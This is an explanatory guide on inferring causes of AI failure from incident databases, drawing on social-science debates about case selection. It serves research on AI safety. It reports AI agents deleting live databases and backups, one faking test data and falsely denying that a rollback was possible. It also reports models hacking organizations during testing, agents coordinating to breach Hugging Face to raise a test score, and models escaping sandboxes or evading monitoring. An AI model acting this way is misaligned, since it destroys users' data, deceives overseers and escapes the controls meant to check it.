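# How to Build Sound Theories of AI Failure from Collections of Incidents

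## What AI incident collections contain and what a theory of failure must explain

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did so. Since 2019 several organizations have gathered public accounts of such events into searchable collections, the largest of which held about 19,000 entries in late 2026. Companies search them for mistakes they might repeat, and policymakers use them as evidence of risk. Some researchers want to use them for the harder task of building a theory of failure, which is a claim about which conditions produce a kind of failure, by what mechanism, and where the claim applies. This is difficult because the collections consist almost entirely of cases that went wrong and then became public. The degree of difficulty depends partly on what an entry contains.

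### One incident and its record

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands as well as write code. The agent deleted the project's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

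The AI Incident Database now lists the event as *Incident 1152*, based on five news reports from outlets such as The Register and Tom's Hardware. The record also has an editorial title and a one-paragraph description of what happened: the agent reportedly deleted the database despite repeated instructions, produced fake data and test results, and wrongly stated that a rollback (restoring an earlier copy) was impossible. Tags list Replit as the alleged developer and deployer; SaaStr, Lemkin and the database's users among the alleged harmed parties; and the Replit agent and its platform among the implicated systems. A machine classifier labeled the incident "lack of capability or robustness", with the AI as the main cause and the failure as unintentional.

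The tags are not entirely clean. "Replit AI agent" appears in both the developer and systems fields, although the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) assigns products to the systems field. Atherton and McGregor also warn that incident counts per company or system reflect current tagging practice and may change after a cleanup.

Their guide also defines the basic terms. An incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. A report is a source document, and several reports may support one incident, so a later lawsuit or apology adds a report without adding an incident. An issue is a hazard that has not yet led to an incident, such as a vulnerability that a paper has demonstrated but nobody has exploited. A variant is a separate event with the same system and substantially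 similar causes and harms. To decide whether AI is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. They do not adjudicate the facts, so each incident in the database is formally an allegation, which is why the word "reportedly" appears in Lemkin's record.

### The main collections in late 2026

The AI Incident Database took aviation as its model. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory, and proposed an archive of what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system. Aviation separates accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident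 if it burns them. McGregor credited shared records with much of the improvement in aviation safety, and cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

AI incident collections differ from aviation records in ways that matter for theory. Aviation records contain flight data and the findings of expert investigators, while the AI Incident Database started from reports in the popular, trade and academic press. Aviation also has settled definitions, whereas the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* acknowledges that AI has none and relies instead on a growing set of editorial rules. McGregor's 2021 definition covered situations in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm", but the 2026 guide requires only that someone allege such harm.

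The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit-style steward, now maintains the AI Incident Database, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide whether each one belongs to a known incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers from May through July. In late September 2026, the newest entry on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697, and report numbers had reached 7977. These figures imply between four and five reports per incident, although the highest incident number somewhat overstates the total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. The typical incident was much better documented in the database's early days, when The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* counted 1,174 articles on 77 incidents, or about fifteen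 each.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles on AI-related events. A small language model filters out clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then filter and label the individual articles in the same way, and each cluster takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles. The monitor counts an event as an incident if it directly or indirectly caused actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and as a hazard if it could plausibly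 lead to such harm.

In autumn 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards combined, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's figure. The gap reflects the collections' rules and methods at least as much as actual events. For example, the monitor is likely to record articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event. It also mislabels some events. The automated reasoning in the OECD's *AI System 'Mia' Detects Breast Cancers Missed by Doctors in NHS Trial* (2024) treats a successful cancer detection as an incident because it led to "harm prevention". The OECD describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor", and researchers would do well to treat its data as a record of media coverage.

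AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, Charlie Pownall began it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and it has since become an open public-interest repository. It covers controversies as well as harms. Anyone can submit a case for review through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which lists demonstrable harm and opaque systems that contributed to a backlash as particular interests. An older description reposted by beSpacific gives more than 1,000 entries, but that figure may be out of date.

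The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model system built by the firm Arcola AI. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes 13 kinds of harm, each rated on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. It reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but advises treating patterns in the data as indicative only. Because the tracker and the database share the same cases, a pattern that appears in both is supported by only one source.

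### Counts, taxonomies, explanations and theories

People use these collections to make four products, which are easy to confuse. The Replit deletion can show how they differ.

A count is the simplest. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor recorded at least four cases of an AI coding tool destroying a user's data. One was Lemkin's, and another involved Google's Gemini command-line tool. In the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive infrastructure commands during a server migration for the entrepreneur Alexey Grigorev. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took down a rental-management platform for 30 hours. These four cases don't show how many sessions ended well, or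 whether deletions became more likely per session. The counts also change, because the database keeps revising its figures for past years, according to a notice in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

A taxonomy sorts cases into kinds. One category, "Lack of capability or robustness", includes Incident 1152, in which a Replit agent deleted a database. The label sounds like a cause, but it explains very little about why the agent deleted the database. Resemblance between incidents can also be superficial. The AI Incident Database's text-matching software lists a case in which a security robot fell into a fountain among the incidents most similar to the Replit deletion.

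An explanation of a single case traces how that event came about. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production (live) database, and that the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production. This suggests that the agent was able to delete live data and that the freeze was only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. The agent's own account, in which it "panicked", deserves little weight, because a model generated that text when Lemkin asked for a reason, and it need not match whatever produced the command.

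A theory of failure has to explain more than the deletion of Lemkin's database. One candidate theory is that coding agents that can run commands on live systems destroy data more often where written instructions are the only safeguard than where access permissions block deletion. An instruction only makes a destructive command less likely, while a permission stops it from taking effect. The theory also makes predictions about cases nobody has examined yet. The Grigorev and PocketOS deletions may support it, but the OECD summaries of them don't establish what permissions the agents had. The summaries attribute the deletions to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards" and to "misinterpreting a routine task", phrases that a language model wrote from news articles.

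### The vocabulary of causes

The candidate theory contains most of the terms that a study of failures needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What the researcher wants to explain | Whether a coding agent deletes live data during a session |
| Condition | A feature of the system, its use or its organization that may help to cause the outcome | The agent holds credentials that permit deletion |
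| Mechanism | The steps that lead from the condition to the outcome | The model issues a wrong command and no permission check stops it |
| Population | All cases that the claim covers, including those in which nothing went wrong | Every session in which a coding agent can run commands on a live system |
| Necessary condition | A condition without which the outcome does not occur | Access to the database: an agent cannot delete what it cannot reach |
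| Sufficient condition | A condition, or combination, that always brings the outcome | A valid delete command, full rights, and a database with no protection against deletion |
| Probabilistic cause | A condition that raises the chance of the outcome | Vague instructions, which make a destructive command more likely |

In symbols, with F for the failure and C for the condition, C is necessary if P(F | not C) = 0 and sufficient if P(F | C) = 1. It is a probabilistic cause if P(F | C) is greater than P(F | not C) with everything else held equal. Much of the difficulty is in holding everything else equal, because users who write vague instructions may also be the ones who keep no backups.

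This difference matters in practice. Suppose that agents with deletion rights destroy live data in 3 of every 10,000 sessions with vague instructions and in 1 of every 10,000 with precise ones, and that agents without those rights never do. Deletion rights are then necessary for the failure but far from sufficient. Vague instructions are neither necessary nor sufficient, but they triple the rate. A company could end the deletions by withdrawing the rights, whereas teaching its staff to write better instructions would only make the deletions rarer. Most conditions that people propose for AI failures, such as weak oversight, are at best probabilistic causes, and a single counterexample does not refute the claim that a condition makes failure more likely.

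### Fixing the outcome first

These terms are usable only once the researcher has defined F, and records can disagree about the outcome of even a single event. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the outcome as "permanent data loss", yet Nolan reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The case is a clear instance of F if F is deletion, but a near miss if F is permanent loss. If F is permanent loss, the relevant condition may be whether the agent could reach the backups. In the Grigorev and PocketOS cases, the agents deleted the backups as well.

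Three outcomes are easily confused: the system malfunctioned, harm occurred, and the harm became public. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a British case in which each had a different cause. An AI tool called Annie summarized the record of a London man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary said he had diabetes and probable heart disease, and attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". Explaining this malfunction means asking why the tool invents content. The harm, a false medical record and apparently a mistaken summons to a diabetic eye screening, also required a human mistake. According to the health service, a reviewer noticed the errors but became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The case became public because a nurse questioned the diagnosis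 at a blood test the man had already booked, and he asked for his full records and spoke to a journalist.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the health service, called the affair a "one-off case of human error". Another employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. These accounts are largely compatible, since Noble was explaining how this error got past the reviewer and the employee why reviewers face so many chances to slip. The employee also said that many elderly or less literate patients might never have known of an issue. This bears on the third outcome, because a condition common among published cases may help people notice harm without contributing to it.

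The collections differ in which of these outcomes they record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, and the AI Incident Database largely does too. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a wrong chatbot answer that no one relies on is usually an issue or a product error, and a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count even as near harm. Deliberate misuse counts, even when the technology worked as designed. Of the five incidents at the top of the database's home page in late September 2026, two concerned police officers who used a license-plate reader system to track women, one concerned sexual deepfakes, and one concerned a knife attacker who had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Only the fifth, an AI scribe that added false drug use to a patient's record, was a malfunction.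 Someone who wants to explain why AI systems malfunction would have to set aside four of those five and look outside the database for malfunctions that a safeguard caught in time.

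## Checking how failures reach the collection

The malfunctions left after this sorting are still a selected group, because most AI failures never reach a collection. Lemkin had an audience when he complained about Replit because he had founded SaaStr. A hobbyist who lost the same data and restored it from a backup that evening would probably have told nobody. Before using records to explain failure, a researcher needs to know how failures get recorded and which kinds are left out.

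### Six filters between a failure and a record

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to notice the harm (detection) and recognize it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it has to exist and survive (recording), and it has to reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition (scope).

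Whether a failure is detected depends on how hard people look for it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. It found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The announcement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. A cluster of incidents in a collection may therefore result as much from increased searching as from an increase in failures.

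Fraud involving AI can go uncounted because victims don't know AI was used or don't report the fraud. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Only about 4,400 mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Some victims presumably never learned that a face or voice was synthetic. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of people who lost money to mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

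The share of failures that ends up in the collection is the product of the pass rates, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆, where p₁ is the share of failures that someone detects, p₂ is the share of detected failures that someone attributes to AI, and so on. This holds even when the filters are related, because each rate applies only to failures that passed the filter before it. The table applies invented rates to 1,000 failures of each of two kinds.

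| Filter | Robotaxi hits a pedestrian: pass rate | Cases left | Credit model wrongly penalizes an applicant: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 90% | 900 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 100% | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 810 | 20% | 20 |
| Capture | 90% | 729 | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 100% | 729 | 80% | 8 |

The collection would hold about 91 robotaxi collisions for every credit decision, although the two were equally common. No single filter accounts for the gap. A law that made every lender disclose its failures would raise the credit figure only from 8 to 40, because the other five filters would still apply.

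Mengesha and colleagues rank incidents by how likely they are to reach a collection. The most likely are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain, such as a fatal robotaxi collision or a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Bias cases that surface through lawsuits have a moderate chance, as do incidents that academics find and journalists don't. Slow, diffuse harms have the lowest chance, especially when they affect marginalized or remote groups. Their example is a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody identifies the pattern. The ranking is a judgment, with no measured rates behind it, but it is still useful for a first check on a theory, because a condition that makes failures more likely to be recorded can look like a cause of failure.

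### Outlets, submitters and public attention

Much of what reaches an incident collection comes through a few people and news outlets. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of them, and the most common sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times. In the AIAAIC repository, 46.9% of incidents were in the United States. The group of people submitting to the AI Incident Database has probably grown since May 2024. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors. Most of them submit articles they come across, so what they read still shapes the data, though some use keyword alerts and machine translation to find more.

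Attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that public interest in AI produces more reports in the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The fiftieth robotaxi to block an ambulance may not make the news, for example. The paper suggests that the drop in coverage is the stronger effect. If so, counts would understate growth in harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using Google search interest to separate changes in risk from spikes in attention, which helps only if searches and news coverage rise and fall together.

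The mix of sources can also change how harmful the failures in a collection appear. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents, merged duplicates among the 602 candidates to leave 487 records, and noted how each case had become public. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in real use or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors. The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry happens to contain.

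Kumar and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on individual publishers. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rose to 31% when they removed the records from one website, embracethered.com, and to 40% when they removed those from the ten largest sources. Few users of incident data run this test, although it needs only a column for the source. Kumar and colleagues warn that the test shows whether a result depends on particular sources but does not produce a corrected estimate.

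### How editorial rules shape the records

Editors' inclusion rules also affect which failures reach a collection. The most important rule for causal work is the AI Incident Database's but-for test, in which editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI program exposed employee data through ordinary access controls. The database excludes this event because no AI component caused the exposure.

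The test makes sense for an archive of AI harm, but it means that every record already depends on a judgment that AI helped cause the harm. Researchers therefore can't use the database to measure how often AI is to blame when something goes wrong, and if a study finds AI causally involved in nearly every incident, that result mostly reflects the admission rule. The judgment may also be unreliable, since editors usually have to make it from news reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the database, accept that such a counterfactual question may be impossible to answer.

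An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome, as when a bank employee stops a victim from transferring money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The database's near misses therefore show harm prevented by bystanders or luck, and hardly ever by built-in safeguards, however well those safeguards work. Editors also normally exclude service outages, errors that stay inside testing, proof-of-concept attacks, and aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events.

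Other rules determine how many records an event produces. Attaching later reports to the existing record keeps publicity from inflating the count. Repeated failures may be undercounted, because editors can file them as variants of a known incident. A fault that recurred 500 times could then have fewer records than a handful of unusual ones. Campaigns may be counted more than once, because a disinformation campaign and a notable deepfake within it can each have a record, sometimes based on the same article. Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign as one record, however many artifacts it left behind.

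Later cleanups, such as merging duplicate names, can also change a company's total even when no new event has occurred. The October 2026 version of the guide expanded the tags for AI agents and coding assistants but does not require editors to add missing system tags to older records. A search by tag could therefore show a rise in agent incidents even if agents failed no more often than before.

Atherton and McGregor write that the database is "weakest when treated as a complete statistical census". They tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) and a clear account of coverage bias. A company's total does not by itself measure its culpability, size, failure rate or relative safety. A high total may come from a broad range of products or from past overtagging. A lack of records from a country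 or sector is not evidence that nothing went wrong there. Product names also need care, because a 2022 system may differ technically from a 2026 system with the same name.

### Seventy-seven matches or three cases

A researcher who knows the rules still has to decide what to count. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for matching entries, then inspected the matches themselves.

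| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: full matches | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: full matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |

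The OECD matches included many duplicates and composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern of harm rather than a single event. Mengesha and colleagues removed both, which reduced 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. The 12 matches in the AI Incident Database were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composites. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all of the very large harm count. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

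The same problem grew threefold, tenfold or many thousandfold in a year, depending on the unit counted. Individual cases tripled in both collections, but the numbers are tiny and the collections draw on much of the same news, so their agreement is weak evidence. All the case counts are far below the roughly 4 million such conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 from usage data. Composites are also hard to build a theory from, because a composite has no single chain of events to reconstruct.

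Agent incidents are also hard to count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Incident Database groups the institute's own incident report with three other sources under Incident 1633. An analyst could count the same testing as one incident or as 19.

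Some cases don't divide naturally into incidents. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find out which ones were hard to record using the database's methods. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. Reports on crashes of automated vehicles sometimes group many accidents without the details needed to tell them apart. Harm to society is even harder to divide into incidents. YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the election, but it isn't clear that any particular viewer suffered harm.

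Combining collections introduces duplicates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. They first limited the monitor's entries to those in which AI had contributed to actual harm, then merged those that repeated an event from the other two collections. Dates were also a problem. Of the 1,901 incidents they analyzed in detail, only 1,036 had a known start date for the harm. The rest carried the date on which a database had listed them, which can be months after the event. An incident can therefore appear to follow a product update or new law that it actually preceded.

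### Events that stay inside companies

Public collections contain only what someone has published or volunteered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyze the reports that developers keep in internal databases. Companies also rarely publish their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies that provide or deploy AI systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

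Many failures appear to stay out of public view. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents had occurred in recent months, in both internal testing and real use. The models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments) or tried to evade monitoring. Many of these incidents had not become public. By then, the AI Incident Database had assigned fewer than 1,700 incident numbers in total.

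The two figures are not directly comparable. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total includes failed attempts and tests in which companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would have failed the scope filter even if the companies had published everything. The count also depends heavily on the threshold for what qualifies as an incident. According to Mills, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 141,000 runs would produce about 2,100 attempts, but Anthropic's July review of that many runs, in different tests, found three hacked organizations.

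The missing harmless episodes are still a serious loss for a theory of failure, because they could show what stopped a misbehaving agent. Without them, the recorded cases can also be very misleading. Mengesha and colleagues found an example in data on cyberattacks against large financial firms, where about 96% of the security incidents in the latest year were confirmed data breaches. Firms probably deal with incidents internally when no data leaks, and only call in the outside investigators who supply the statistics when a breach warrants it. If so, the figure doesn't show that attackers who cause an incident almost always get the data.

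### What reporting laws add and leave out

Mandatory reporting mainly affects the disclosure filter. Since 2021, for example, the US road-safety regulator has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that meet set criteria, such as a tow-away or a hospital admission, if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury. The register therefore includes minor collisions that no journalist would cover, as well as fatal ones. The data still need cleaning, because two companies may report the same crash and early reports are often incomplete.

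The laws on AI in general give outside researchers much less.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, under a definition that excludes many harms | Reports go to national authorities or the EU AI Office, which have no mandate to combine or publish them |
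| California SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No disclosure required |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No disclosure required |

According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. The great majority of AI systems in use were therefore not subject to any such requirement.

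A 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tested two of these laws. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board and hacked the company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organization GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants regulators to specify which data developers must keep, which would help at the recording filter.

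Even if a broad law made reporting mandatory, gaps in the evidence could leave the cause of a reported failure unknown. Paeth and colleagues note that a company's logs may not capture enough of what a system did, and that someone may destroy them. Customers can also alter a system in ways its developer never sees.

### An audit before using a collection

A researcher can make most of these checks with a downloaded copy of the collection and its source reports.

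1. Save a dated copy of the data and of the editorial rules, and note when the rules or tags last changed.
2. Choose the unit of analysis, such as an event, a harmed person or a campaign. Read a random sample of about 50 matching records with their sources, and count the duplicates, composites, tests and hazards.
3. Go through the six filters and write down, before any analysis, whether failures with the suspected condition would pass more easily than failures without it.
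4. Sort the records by outlet, submitter, language and route to publication. Repeat the main result without the largest source.
5. Find out whether each date refers to the event, the first report or the database entry.
6. Look for a second list that someone compiled in a different way, such as a crash register or court filings, and see how many of its cases the collection contains.
7. List the failures that could not have reached the collection, and narrow the theory's claim to exclude them.

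## What can be inferred when every case is a failure

An audit can show which failures a collection is likely to miss, but every record in the collection is still a failure. Suppose a researcher finds that in 95% of the records, nobody reviewed the AI system's output before it took effect. That figure alone does not show that missing review causes failures, because most deployments that went well may have lacked review too. Social scientists use the term "selection on the dependent variable" for choosing cases because they show the outcome to be explained. Their decades of debate about it have made it fairly clear what such cases can establish.

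### Labor repression and economic growth

Geddes (1990) gave a well-known warning about case selection in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars of economic development had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown very fast. In all five, the government had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that labor repression helps an economy grow. Some argued that repression attracts foreign investors, and others that an export industry needs cheap and disciplined workers. Both mechanisms were plausible.

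Geddes pointed out that this design provides only half the information needed. It shows what the fast-growing countries have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries lack it. To find out, Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression, from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence). The next step was to compare these scores with growth in national income per person from 1960 to 1982.

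| Countries compared | Relationship between repression and growth |
|---|---|
| The five fast growers | None visible |
| Seven East Asian countries | r² = .56 |
| Developing countries generally | r² = .07, with a slightly negative slope |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | r² = .01 |

Here r² is the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line fit on labor repression accounts for. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation. Across the developing world, repression accounted for almost none of it, because slow-growing countries repressed labor about as often as fast-growing ones.

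Specialists on East Asia chose their countries by region, but this came close to choosing by growth, because the region grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Similarly, someone who studies the AI systems named in lawsuits comes close to choosing by failure, even if they never ask whether a system failed.

The five fast growers in Geddes's study all scored fairly high on repression, but within the group more repression did not go with more growth. Geddes cautioned that these five cases contain too little information to show either that repression causes growth, as a careless case-study researcher might conclude, or that it has no effect, as a careless statistician might. The wider comparison does not prove that repression is useless for growth either, because it leaves out every other influence.

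### How a selected sample can hide a cause

The scholars Geddes criticized did not compare the fast growers with any other cases. A different error occurs when a researcher does make comparisons, but only among cases with high outcomes. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) illustrates this error with hypothetical data on regional governments, in which civic engagement improves government performance. Over the full set of governments, the best-fitting line is y = 15.5 + .77x, so ten more points of engagement go with 7.7 more points of performance. If the researcher keeps only the governments that score 120 or more on performance, the slope falls to .18, and ten more points of engagement appear to raise performance by only 1.8 points.

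The slope falls because weakly engaged regions enter the sample only if they have unusually large advantages of other kinds, which make up for most of what they lack in engagement. A region with an engagement score of 80 should reach a performance of about 77, so it can pass the cutoff of 120 only if something else, such as wealth, adds another 43 points.

The same thing can happen with AI incidents if severe harm is more likely to make the news. Suppose that harm tends to be worse the longer an agent runs unsupervised. An agent that ran alone for five minutes will appear in a collection only if something else made it unusually dangerous, such as full access to a bank's systems. Among the recorded incidents, time without supervision may then seem to have little effect on severity, even though it has a large effect across agents in general.

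Collier and Mahoney reserve the term "selection bias" for this flattening of a real relationship and call the lack of any contrast in the outcome the "no-variance" problem. A researcher who looks for what all failures share may mistake a common feature for a cause, while one who compares severe failures with slightly less severe ones may overlook a real cause. Choosing cases by the suspected cause instead of the outcome avoids the flattening, at least when the relationship is linear, because a case with any given level of the cause can still turn out well or badly.

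This distinction casts some doubt on Geddes's own example. Flattening should have weakened the relationship among the fast-growing East Asian countries, but it was much stronger there. Collier and Mahoney suspect that repression works differently in different places, or that the choice and scoring of countries affected the result. Three of the seven East Asian countries seem to be missing from the comparison of more advanced countries. That comparison also counts Chile and Argentina as repressive countries with slow growth, although Collier and Mahoney think intense labor mobilization had helped cause the crises that left growth low. They think adding the three countries and rescoring Chile, Argentina and Uruguay would produce a substantial positive correlation. They call this conclusion tentative, and it leaves open whether repression helps growth. Geddes's logical point still holds, because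 five similar success stories could not have shown whether it does.

The dispute also shows that comparison cases have to fall within the theory's scope. Geddes tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions on nine Latin American countries, but Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy agrarian states without a colonial past. A theory about coding agents could likewise appear to fail if someone tested it on a mixture of agents, chatbots and self-driving cars.

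### Two worlds with nearly the same records

An invented example shows how little can be inferred from a common feature of recorded failures alone. Companies of one type have 10,000 AI deployments, 8,000 of them without human review. In World 1, review makes no difference to the failure rate, but failures without review are five times as likely to be recorded, perhaps because companies with reviewers learn of failures early and settle them privately. In World 2, review cuts the failure rate by three quarters, and every failure is recorded.

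| | World 1, no review | World 1, review | World 2, no review | World 2, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Chance of being recorded | .5 | .1 | 1 | 1 |
| Records | 40 | 2 | 80 | 5 |

About 95% of the records lack review in World 1 (40 of 42) and about 94% in World 2 (80 of 85). A researcher with only the records could not tell the two worlds apart. Yet requiring review everywhere would prevent 60 of the 85 failures in World 2 and none in World 1.

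A short derivation shows what the records mix together. Let C be the condition (no review), F a failure and R a record of it. The number of records with the condition is the number of deployments, N, multiplied by three probabilities:

N × P(C) × P(F | C) × P(R | F, C)

The number of records without the condition has the same form, with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first number by the second removes N and leaves three ratios:

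odds of C among records = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(F | C) / P(F | not C)] × [P(R | F, C) / P(R | F, not C)]

The odds of a condition are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. **Odds among records = odds in the population × risk ratio × reporting ratio**. The risk ratio is the failure rate of deployments with the condition divided by the failure rate of those without it. The reporting ratio is the probability that a failure with the condition is recorded divided by the probability that a failure without it is recorded, and it depends on the six filters between a failure and a record. The equation is 20 = 4 × 1 × 5 in World 1 and 16 = 4 × 4 × 1 in World 2.

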